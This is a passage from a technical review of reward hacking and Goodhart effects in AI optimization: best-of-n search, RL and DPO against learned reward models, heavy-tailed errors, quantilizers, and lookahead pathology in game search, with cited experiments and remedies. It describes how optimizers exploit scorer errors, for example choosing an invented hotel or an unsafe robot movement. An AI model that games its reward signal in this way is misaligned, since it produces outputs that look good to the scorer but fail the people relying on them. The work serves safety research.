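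Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, claim that under best-of-n the true value steadily rises, steadily falls, or changes direction exactly once as $n$ increases. They state this for any bounded true value, which is too strong. Suppose plans in the top 1 percent of scores are excellent, those in the top 0.01 percent are terrible, and those in the top 0.0001 percent are excellent again. The true value would rise, fall and rise again as $n$ increased. A single change of direction is guaranteed only when the curve of true value against score changes direction once. This matters for their proposed fix, which is to find the best $n$ from a sample of plans with known true values and stop there.

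Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, are more favorable to best-of-n. They prove that if an evaluator rarely misranks two typical outputs, best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ achieves an optimal win rate (how often people would prefer its choice to an output taken directly from the model). They acknowledge that it can still fail when $n$ is too large. The blind-spot example fits both findings, since the evaluator is nearly perfect on pairs and works well with about 50 plans.

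Win rate is a poor guide to catastrophic failures because it counts a ruined holiday and a slightly worse hotel as one loss each. Developers who judge by win rate also have little reason to search widely. Beirami and colleagues show that the win rate of best-of-n against the original model cannot exceed $n/(n+1)$, so choosing the best of ten drafts can already win up to 91 percent of comparisons.

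The Bayesian remedy works against the blind spot only if the system's model of its own errors includes such blind spots. A system that modeled its errors as normally distributed would cut the score of 10 to perhaps 5 and still rank the plan first. If its model included the fact that one plan in 1,000 gets a false score of 10, it would reject the plan as flawed. Yudkowsky makes a similar point, that treating a score as uncertain gives no protection against a mistake the system does not represent as possible.

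### A policy that imitates the search

A developer can run best-of-n on many requests and train a policy to imitate the winners. Beirami and colleagues note, for example, that Meta's Llama 2 was trained partly on best-of-n outputs. If the imitation is perfect, the policy proposes the flawed plan exactly as often as the search chose it, which is 1 percent of the time for best-of-10, 10 percent for best-of-100, and 63 percent for best-of-1,000. The policy doesn't compare plans at run time, but its plans have the same average true value as the search's because imitation preserves the optimization pressure the search applied in training.

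The pressure also multiplies if the developer searches again. The best of ten drafts from a policy that imitates best-of-100 has the same distribution as the best of 1,000 drafts from the original model. Each stage looks harmless when applied alone to the original model, giving an average true value of 1.5 or 1.8, but together they lower it to −2.0. Three rounds of imitating best-of-10 are likewise equivalent to best-of-1,000. A loop like expert iteration can therefore apply far more pressure than any one of its searches, unless something such as the real result of a game corrects the evaluator during the loop.

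Imitation is imperfect in practice, so a policy might never learn a plan that appears in only 1 percent of its examples. It also doesn't look for new flaws in the score, as a search would. Developers can also test a fixed policy before release and may notice that it recommends a hotel that doesn't exist in one request out of ten.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which a measure can fail when someone selects for it.

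- **Regressional:** the measure is an imperfect guide to the goal, so selecting for it also selects for the difference between them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The noisy evaluator is a pure case.
- **Extremal:** selection reaches a range where the usual relationship breaks down. Cheap flights are usually good value, but a three-euro fare to Lisbon is probably a misprint. The blind spot is this kind of failure.
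- **Causal:** the measure and the goal go together without one producing the other. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model might learn to reward length, and selecting for it would bring longer answers that are no better.
- **Adversarial:** someone manipulates the measure. Hotel owners might buy fake reviews because they know an assistant will read them.

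*Embedded Agency* calls the regressional kind the easiest to deal with, since Bayesian adjustment handles it, and the extremal kind harder to anticipate, because behavior changes sharply as a system is scaled up. The adversarial kind also undermines an assumption in both worked examples, that the errors stay fixed as the search widens. If travel assistants became common, fraudsters would have more reason to invent hotels, and flawed plans might rise from one in 1,000 to one in 50. A search of 100 plans would then include at least one flawed plan 87 percent of the time.

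### Heavy-tailed errors

The blind-spot example assumes that the flawed plan is bad. A separate line of work asks what happens when errors are unrelated to true value but are occasionally enormous. An error $X$ is heavy-tailed if the chance of its exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential curve:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,\Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for all } t > 0.$$

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study the average true value of a plan chosen at random from those scoring above a threshold, as the threshold rises. This average grows without limit if the errors are independent of true value, their tail falls faster than any exponential, and true value has no upper limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed and true values have a sufficiently lighter tail, the average returns to that of all plans (the proof also needs the tail to be fairly regular).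 An extremely high score then almost always comes from one huge error, so it carries almost no information about whether the plan is good. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly reports that normal errors do little harm, but that when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, score and true value are negatively correlated among the top-scoring options.

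Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for the heavy-tailed result, in which selection achieves nothing. Independent errors cannot make best-of-n worse, on average, than picking a plan at random. If a plan's error stays the same, raising its true value can only improve its chance of winning, so selection favours good plans, if only slightly. Selection does worse than random only if errors are larger on bad plans than on good ones, as with the invented hotel. That blind spot causes harm without a heavy tail, since its largest error is 15.

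A heavy tail matters more when developers rely on a KL penalty. In training a language model against a reward model, they usually maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[U] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is to keep the policy near outputs that the reward model can judge. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed scores, some policy reaches any average score you like while its divergence from $\pi_0$ stays as close to zero as you like. It does this by behaving almost exactly like the original model and very occasionally producing an output with an astronomical score.

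Suppose the chance of a score above $x$ is $x^{-3}$. A policy that produced outputs scoring above a million once in 100,000 attempts would raise its average score by at least 10, while diverging from the original model by only about 0.0003 nats. If the chance were $e^{-x}$, the same change would require a divergence of about 10 nats. In the first, heavy-tailed case, the divergence penalty barely discourages this exploitation of the score, and true value stays at about the original model's level. Kwa and colleagues do not claim that training would necessarily find such a policy. They think it more likely that score and divergence would both grow, in which case true value could improve.

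They also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. Scores from Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, looked roughly normally distributed across 16,000 outputs of a Llama chat model. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. An automated search for high-scoring strings found extremely improbable text with only modest scores. Using the best string 1 percent of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02. This suggests light tails, although no search could cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible strings.

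Light tails do not settle the matter, because researchers have measured overoptimization in reward models all the same. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that errors depend on true value, and they show how little dependence it takes. In their example, true values are standard normal. Plans between −1 and 1 get a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other plans get exact scores. The error averages zero at every level of true value and has a light tail. But a very high score now nearly always belongs to a middling plan with a lucky error, so the average true value of the chosen plans never rises above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because the highest scores favor the best of the middling plans.)

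The tail of the error distribution therefore determines whether the gains from search last when errors are independent of true value. The dependence between error and true value among top-scoring plans determines whether search can do worse than no search. The argument about AI values requires this dependence and requires the errors to fall on terrible plans, rather than merely disappointing ones.

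### Limiting how far selection can go

Developers who cannot find out how the errors are distributed can instead limit the selection. In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, which takes a trusted base distribution of actions, such as those a person might choose, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ as ranked by score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the guarantee. If $c(a)$ is the hidden cost of action $a$, and no cost is negative, then

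$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c].$$

A quantilizer never chooses any action more than $1/q$ times as often as the base distribution does, so picking from the top 10 percent can make a disaster at most ten times as likely, whatever mistakes the evaluator makes. This bound requires no assumption about tails or dependence. According to a comment on *Explained simply*, a post about quantilizers, Taylor also proved that no method can do better if all we know about the hidden cost is that the base distribution keeps it low on average.

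The same limit applies to best-of-n, with $n$ in place of $1/q$, but best-of-n achieves slightly less true value for the same risk. With the blind-spot evaluator, the average true value is 1.7 when picking from the top 10 percent and 1.5 for best-of-10. It is 1.9 when picking from the top 1 percent and 1.8 for best-of-100. A quantilizer that picks from the top 0.1 percent always chooses the flawed plan, so $q$ must still be set sensibly. Sriraman and Block use a related principle in their version of best-of-n, which penalizes outputs that the original model would be unlikely to write. They prove that its win rate does not decay as $n$ grows.

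The guarantee is useful only if the base distribution is itself reasonably safe. *When to use quantilization* argues for using human behavior as the base because people may forget to write some failures into a reward function, but are unlikely to leave out mistakes they often make. If a disaster is bad enough, though, even a tenfold increase in a tiny chance may be unacceptable. The limit also weakens over repeated decisions, and MIRI's summary acknowledges that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. An assistant that picks from the top 10 percent at each of five steps could make a harmful sequence up to 100,000 times as likely as under the base distribution.

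## Experiments on searching and training against a learned scorer

Ordinary tests don't show whether a reward model gives its highest scores to bad outputs. A developer can test this more directly by holding the reward model fixed, raising the optimization pressure step by step, and measuring the true quality of the outputs. Measuring true quality is hard because people would have to judge an enormous number of outputs.

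### A gold scorer in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model picked the better answer in 100,000 pairs written by a language model. The researchers used 90,000 of these choices to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized answers against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

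They applied pressure in two ways, with best-of-n on up to 60,000 answers per question and with reinforcement learning. Under both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these curves fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ the strength of the decline, and each method has its own values. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

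According to the formula, the decline is gradual. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to the original model's level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at 50 samples, the gold score would not fall back to its starting level until about 340,000 samples. In the earlier example of an evaluator with one blind spot, the peak also came at about 50 samples, but search was worse than a random choice at about 500 samples. These experiments support the strong form of SELECTION, in which a wider search does worse than a narrower one, but the harm is much milder than in that example.

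Larger proxies reached higher gold scores and had a smaller $\beta$. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Larger language models gained less from the optimization, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence as those of smaller models. This comparison covered only two model sizes.

One example from the experiment shows a weakness in its design. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 chose "A sponge", the right answer. Best-of-100 chose a description of a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. Best-of-30,000 chose a definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge's 0.48. So the gold model makes mistakes too. The experiment measures only how the proxy fails to match the gold model, so it misses any failure of the gold model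 to match what people want.

### Search and training at equal KL divergence

As KL divergence increased, best-of-n raised the gold score faster than reinforcement learning did and began to lower it sooner. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the two methods, so this may not mean that training is a less damaging way to use a flawed scorer.

KL divergence measures how much the outputs differ from the original model's, regardless of what the change achieves. Best-of-n selects among the original model's answers by score alone, so all of its divergence comes from selecting for higher scores. Reinforcement learning can also change the answers in ways the scorer ignores, such as writing "however" more often than "but", and these changes add to the divergence. A small, well-aimed change can also have a large effect on behavior while adding very little divergence. KL is therefore a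 poor measure for comparing optimization pressure between two methods, though it is useful within one.

The methods looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores early on, but reached a higher peak gold score. This fits the earlier argument that a policy can learn an evaluator's mistakes during training.

Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. Gao and colleagues caution that other training settings might give a different result.

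Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the gold-and-proxy design with newer models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. For each of 128 test prompts, they sampled 8,192 responses from a small Qwen3 model. They compared best-of-n with an idealized form of reinforcement learning, which gives each response $y$ in the same pool a probability proportional to

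$$\exp\big(\lambda\,\hat r(y)\big),$$

where $\hat r(y)$ is the proxy's score and $\lambda$ sets the pressure. This is the exact solution, within the pool, to the problem of maximizing the score with a KL penalty. The highest gold score depended on the amount of preference data in much the same way under both methods. The comparison avoids the accidents of real training, but for the same reason it can't show what happens when training produces responses that the original model would almost never write.

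### How much pressure the data can support

Aouad and colleagues also asked how the safe amount of pressure depends on the data behind the scorer. They assume that true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data, $p$ the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and $K$ the KL divergence allowed, then the average gain in true quality is at most

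$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

At low optimization pressure, the KL divergence $K$ limits the gain. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, the data no longer contain enough information to separate the good responses from the very best, and more pressure brings no further gain. The KL divergence of best-of-n is usually close to $\log n - 1$, which suggests letting $n$ grow roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

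Under this formula, the limit rises slowly as relevant comparisons are added. Doubling it requires quadrupling the logarithm, which could mean going from about a thousand relevant comparisons to a trillion. In the experiments, the researchers varied the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and the peak gold score grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. However, $\log M$ fitted almost as well, particularly for the smallest proxy, so the exact law remains uncertain.

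The theory predicts a plateau, whereas Gao and colleagues observed a fall. The proof that the limit is nearly achievable uses a scorer that gives each response its expected quality given the data, so a response unlike any in the data gets an average score. Scoring this way is the Bayesian adjustment that Smith and Winkler recommended for the optimizer's curse. With such a scorer, extra pressure cannot lower the expected true quality. Real reward models can give very high scores to responses even when the data contain no good evidence about their quality, and these scores make further search harmful.

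### Training without a reward model

Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The best-known method is direct preference optimization, or DPO. It relies on the fact that the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ has a known form, which can be solved for the reward:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \text{constant}.$$

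Here $\pi_0$ is the original model. The language model's probabilities therefore imply a reward for every answer, and training adjusts these probabilities so that preferred answers get a higher implied reward than rejected ones. The method never samples and scores new answers.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and had GPT-4 judge how often the models' summaries beat those in the dataset. With all three methods, the models' summaries won more often and then less often as the KL divergence grew. Under loose KL constraints, the largest models did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately. The largest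 model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in $d$, fitted about equally well. The difference between the two formulas may therefore be only weak evidence about how search and training differ.

These results are also weaker evidence for SELECTION than the gold-and-proxy experiments. The implied reward changes throughout training, so there is no fixed scorer, and Rafailov and colleagues say the causes of the decline may differ from those in ordinary reinforcement learning. They looked at one possible cause, a bias toward longer answers. Smaller models relied on length more, but correcting for it did not prevent the decline.

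### Best-of-n on problems with known answers

Experiments on mathematics problems with known answers do not need a gold model. The scorer can still be an ordinary reward model, and the researchers check whether the chosen answer is right.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, tested best-of-N sampling with several language models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used OASST, a general reward model, to score $n$ sampled answers to each problem and chose the highest-scoring one. As $n$ increased, the chosen answer's score rose, while accuracy improved at first and then fell.

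They also prove a limit that applies to every selection method. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the scorer's average squared error on the original model's outputs, and let $C$ measure how much a better policy concentrates on outputs that the original model rarely writes. For any selection method, some true reward and some scorer with this error exist for which the method falls short of the better policy by at least

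$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

For example, a policy that picks at random from the best 1 percent of the outputs has a $C$ of 100. If the scorer's root-mean-square error is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall can be at least 0.25. This error is an average, so the scorer could be exactly right on 99 percent of outputs and completely wrong on the other 1 percent, which may be the ones a search selects.

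Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, report a much larger drop. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write up to 512 answers to each question and used a reward model, OASST, to choose among them. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy peaked at 17.3 percent and fell to 1.7 percent at 512 answers. On GSM8K and MATH-500, a harder set of mathematics problems, it fell from its peak by 7.7 and 3.0 percentage points respectively. OASST is meant for assistant conversations in general, so accuracy might fall less with a scorer made for these tasks.

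Khalaf and colleagues trained proxies with about 44 million parameters on the verdicts of a gold model and tested them on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. They used 10,000 to 80,000 training comparisons and corrupted 25 percent of the labels in half the runs. The usual rise and fall in the gold score was more pronounced with corrupted labels and with less data. In some runs the gold score fell from the start. In a few with corrupted labels, it fell or stayed flat and then rose again at large $n$, so a decline is not inevitable, and a decline over part of the range doesn't show what an even wider search would do.

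Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n can be suboptimal when the goal is a high average true reward. Sriraman and Block, who get a more favorable result for win rate, reply that people usually compare answers in pairs and have no numerical true reward to average. That defense may be enough for a chat assistant, but the argument about AI values concerns rare and terrible answers, which barely affect a win rate.

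### Searching more thoroughly

Best-of-n considers only the outputs that the model samples. In 2019, Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne used exact search to find the highest-scoring translation of a sentence among all possible ones. The score was the probability that a translation model gave to the whole translation. For more than half of the test sentences, the highest-scoring translation was the empty string.

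If a model gives each word of a good 20-word translation a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of $0.7^{20}$, or about 0.0008. If it also gives a probability of 0.001 to ending the sentence before the first word, the empty translation scores higher. Beam search, the usual method, worked well partly because it kept only a few promising partial translations and rarely found the true maximum.

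This is the clearest case of a better search producing a useless result, but the scorer was unusual. Nobody had trained the model to rank complete translations by quality, and its bias towards short ones was simple enough that setting a minimum length largely prevented empty outputs. A reward model trained on comparisons would probably not prefer an empty answer, though it might have subtler flaws.

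A tree search can also fail because it scores unfinished solutions. In 2025, Fei Yu, Yingru Li and Benyou Wang studied searches in which a learned verifier chose which partial solutions to mathematics problems to continue. With a small budget, these searches beat independent sampling. As the budget grew, the advantage shrank and then reversed, because the verifier sometimes discarded every path that could have led to a correct answer. This can happen when the verifier scores correct solutions too low partway through, even if no wrong solution gets an unusually high score. Independent sampling avoids this problem because it completes every solution it starts.

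### A robot with a faulty simulator

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested best-of-n on a simulated robot arm, where a bad choice can cause a collision. A trained policy proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A physics simulator predicted the result of each sequence and scored it for safety and progress, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring one. Because the scorer used a simulator rather than a learned model, the researchers could introduce specific errors and compare the results with those of an accurate simulator. They added noise to the predicted positions of objects, or made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly.

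| Tasks | Simulator error | Candidates | Completed safely | Broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 | None | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
| All 60 | Average of the three errors | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |
| Near people, hardest level | Arm too strong | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Avoiding obstacles, easiest level | Arm too strong | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% |
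| Handing over a soda | Noisy positions | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
| Placing a banana | Arm too weak | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |

Averaged over all tasks, search with a faulty simulator still helped a little. The researchers chose the last four rows because they show declines, and the two single tasks had only ten attempts at each number of candidates. The obstacle tasks also partly recovered at 75 candidates. The results are good evidence that wider search can hurt on particular tasks, but not that it usually does.

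A more controlled test gives better evidence of the mechanism. The researchers saved the robot's situation and all 75 candidate movements at many decision points, then chose a movement from the first 5, or from larger sets up to all 75. They excluded every candidate that the noisy simulator predicted to be unsafe. The number of decisions in which the chosen movement was actually unsafe still rose, from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with all 75. With more candidates, the selection more often picked a dangerous movement that scored well and that the simulator predicted to be safe, and no filter that relies on the same simulator can remove these cases.

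The harm can be greater with learned scorers. Khattar and colleagues cite research by Bakshi and Bose in which planning with a reward learned from human preferences cut the true return by up to 76 percent. Best-of-n with such a reward could do worse than taking a single action.

### What the remedies recover

If wide search does harm because the top score often belongs to an overrated output, then relying less on the top score should help. Soft best-of-n tests this. It draws $n$ candidates and picks candidate $i$ with probability

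$$\frac{e^{\lambda \hat r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda \hat r_j}},$$

where $\hat r_i$ is its score. With $\lambda = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\lambda$ grows, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n.

With a well-chosen $\lambda$, Khalaf and colleagues reached about the same peak as best-of-n, and true quality then stayed nearly level as $n$ increased. In the runs where any selection lowered true quality, the best setting was $\lambda = 0$, which ignores the scorer. Finding the right $\lambda$ requires true scores for a sample of outputs. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting these from a stronger model that is too expensive to run on every output, but this only helps if the stronger model doesn't share the scorer's mistakes.

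On the robot, soft selection from 75 candidates raised safe completion from 48.7 to 53.0 percent when the simulated arm was too weak, and from 47.8 to 52.2 percent when it was too strong. With noisy positions, the gain was only about one point. The 53.0 percent is higher than the 49.8 percent that ordinary best-of-n reached with an accurate simulator. That difference could be chance, but the accurate simulator's score is also only a proxy, because it covers only the next five control steps. Khattar and colleagues also tried changing the weights on safety and progress, which helped a lot on the hardest tasks near people but made results worse overall when the simulated arm was too weak.

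Other remedies assume that overrated outputs tend to be unfamiliar. Huang and colleagues replace best-of-n with a form of random selection that limits how much more likely any output can become than it was under the original model. On GSM8K, accuracy levelled off with this method, whereas it declined with best-of-n. But according to Sriraman and Block, best-of-n with a well-tuned $n$ mostly did better in the same experiments, either in accuracy or in the number of samples it needed. So the main benefit of Huang and colleagues' method seems to be that developers don't have to find the right $n$.

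Yu and colleagues consider this restriction too conservative because it penalizes every unusual answer equally. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers. When the network's prediction is far off, the answer is probably unlike those the reward model can judge, so the method subtracts a penalty from its score. The table gives the peak accuracy and the accuracy at 512 answers.

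| Chosen by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty recovered most of the loss on GSM8K, which supports the idea that the reward model's worst errors occur on unfamiliar answers. On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, choosing the most familiar answer worked better than using the reward model, so the reward model apparently added little there except errors. The type of familiarity also matters. When the small network had to predict a random network's activations, accuracy on GSM8K with 512 answers never exceeded 74.9 percent.

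Checking an answer's familiarity takes about as much computation as scoring it. The method would also tend to reject correct answers reached in an original way. This matters little for school mathematics but could matter a great deal for an unsolved problem, where a wide search is most useful.

An ensemble of several reward models can catch errors that the models don't all share. Thomas Coste and colleagues tested this with a gold-and-proxy design and found that using the lowest score in the ensemble, or penalizing outputs on which the models disagreed, greatly reduced overoptimization. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Reward models trained on similar data can share a mistake, and each additional model increases the compute needed for scoring.

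A developer can also correct the scorer during optimization by collecting new human judgments on the current policy's outputs and training a new reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If $k$ rounds of training each cover an equal part of the distance $d$, the final gold score is

$$d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k),$$

which is higher than the result of a single round by $\beta d\log k$. They did not test this prediction. It assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, and it must break down when $k$ becomes very large. It also assumes that people can judge the new outputs correctly. For a summary that is fairly easy, but the flaw in a travel plan may not be apparent until someone arrives at a hotel that doesn't exist.

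## Search depth and value errors in games and planning systems

Best-of-n compares complete answers, but a planner can also search by looking further ahead, which can correct an evaluator's errors or exploit them. If a chess program looks far enough ahead to reach checkmate, the rules determine the result and it doesn't need an estimate. If it stops earlier, an evaluator has to score the positions where it stops, and the search chooses among those scores, including the wrong ones.

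*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces the pairing of a search function with an evaluation function to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. The classic search method, minimax, assumes that each player makes the best move for their own side. It searches every move as far ahead as it can, because a move that looks harmless can lead to an attack many moves later.

### One overvalued position

Suppose a game lasts three moves: the program moves, its opponent replies, and the program moves again. The rules then award the program between 0 and 10 points. If the program starts with move A, it can get at most 6 or 7 points, depending on which of two replies the opponent makes. If it starts with B, it can get at most 1 or 9. The opponent will choose the reply that leaves the program with the lower number, so A is worth 6 and B is worth 1. The evaluator scores every position correctly except one, which it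 scores as 8 although it is worth 1.

| Moves searched | Score of A | Score of B | Program plays | Points it gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | A | 6 |
| 2 | 6 (lower of 6 and 7) | 8 (lower of 8 and 9) | B | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | A | 6 |

Searching two moves ahead gives a worse result than searching one, because it reaches the overvalued position. Searching three moves ahead reaches the actual result and removes the error. In a longer game, a three-move search would still end in estimates, and many more of them, because the number of positions grows with every move. A deeper search could then expose one error and encounter another. If the evaluator misjudged every position in the twenty moves after B, searching ten moves ahead would not help.

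The opponent's choices give some protection against overvalued positions. On the opponent's turns, the search takes the lowest score, so an overvalued position matters only if no other reply looks worse for the program. If the evaluator had scored the other position after B as 5, the program would have played A. A travel assistant choosing a hotel has no opponent in its search, so it lacks this protection against overvalued plans.

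Deeper search can correct mistakes about consequences, but not mistakes about what to value. By looking further ahead, an assistant planning a holiday in Lisbon might predict that a guest could not check in to an invented hotel. But if it wrongly treats attractive photographs as the point of a holiday, it will still prefer the wrong hotel even if it predicts the whole stay perfectly. In chess, the rules define what counts as winning, so this second kind of error cannot arise at the end of the game. The ERROR premise covers both kinds.

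### When looking further makes play worse

In the early 1980s, Don Beal, Dana Nau and Judea Pearl studied artificial games in which a deeper minimax search led to worse decisions. Researchers call this lookahead pathology. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) review the later work in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*. In the early games, whether a final position was a win or a loss did not depend on its neighbors, and later studies found that correlations between neighboring positions were enough to remove the effect. In 2010, Nau and colleagues concluded that pathology is strongest when each position offers many moves, nearby positions differ greatly in value, and the evaluator uses only a few distinct scores. They found it in parts of chess and in some variants of the board game kalah, but it was not widespread in real games.

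Nguyen and Ramanujan then tested Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaZero uses, on generated games in which every position is a win or a loss under perfect play. A winning position always has at least one winning move, and each of its other moves loses with probability $\gamma$. They generated 500 games for each setting and gave the search between 10 and 100,000 simulations. With $\gamma = 1$, more search eventually led to worse choices at every setting. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this happened mainly when there were many moves per position and the search spread its simulations widely. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the effect almost disappeared.

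These failures do not require an overvalued position. The search judges a move by averaging the results of the positions it leads to. After the right first move, the program is winning, and after a wrong one it is losing, but both moves lead to a mixture of won and lost positions further on. If each position has $b$ moves, the formulas in the paper imply that the difference between the two shares of won positions, $d$ moves later, is

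$$\left(1 - \gamma + \frac{\gamma}{b}\right)^{d}.$$

With two moves per position and $\gamma = 1$, the difference halves with every move and is about 0.1 percentage points after ten. A search that spreads its effort evenly runs most of its simulations at these depths, where the right and wrong moves look the same. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that this problem can occur even with a perfect evaluator. Their proof assumes extremely even exploration, but the problem also appeared in their experiments under much less extreme settings.

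The result is therefore weak evidence for SELECTION, because a search can get worse without choosing any overrated plan. It is also unclear how often this happens outside artificial games. $\gamma$ varied across the chess positions that Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled, and was above 0.9 in 40 to 50 percent of them. Chess programs generally get stronger with more search.

### Errors that averaging does not remove

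Silver and colleagues suggested that AlphaZero's averaging tends to cancel its network's errors. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, de Vries and colleagues, 2026) explains why this may work only in part. Early versions of Monte Carlo tree search often played random moves to the end of the game, so each simulation gave a new result and the errors averaged out. A neural network gives a position the same score every time, so evaluating it again adds no information. Its errors on different positions may also be correlated or biased in one direction.

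Their method runs many simulations in parallel and merges those that end at the same position. It then estimates how many independent evaluations the remaining ones are worth. If $w_i$ is each position's share of the total weight, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

For example, if four of ten equally weighted simulations end at the same position and the other six end at different ones, the ten together count as about 4.5 evaluations. This count corrects for exact duplicates, but the evaluations of ten different positions can share the same error. Such searches still work extremely well in practice.

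Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, reduce the influence of scores that are likely to be wrong. They start from each action's estimated advantage, which is how much better it seems than what the current policy would do on average, and multiply it by

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the error in the estimate and $\tau^2$ is the expected variance of the true advantages. The method reduces an estimated advantage of 10 to 1 if $\sigma^2$ is nine times $\tau^2$. It reduces an estimate of 4 to 2 if the two variances are equal, so the action with the lower estimate ranks first. This correction is much like Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse, applied to each decision. The method improved a version of AlphaZero in chess and in Go on a small 9×9 board. It assumes that errors average zero, so it offers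 little protection against a consistent bias.

### Planning inside a learned model

AlphaZero is given the exact rules of its games. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learns a model of what its actions will lead to and searches inside that model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) explains that this model predicts only what the search needs, such as future rewards and values, rather than everything about the next state.

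A planner that uses a learned model can also select for the model's errors. In model exploitation, the planner chooses a sequence of actions because the model wrongly predicts a good result. For example, if the model's training data included no cars hitting walls, a driving agent might plan a shortcut through a wall.

MuZero's learned policy limits this problem by steering the search towards actions the agent would probably take anyway. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) reports that the model can become increasingly inaccurate when predicting the results of a policy unlike the one that collected its data. The researchers also ran the search without the learned policy's guidance, treating all actions as equally promising. This worked to some extent after some training in Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. It failed completely in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing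 task, and the Atari game Breakout.

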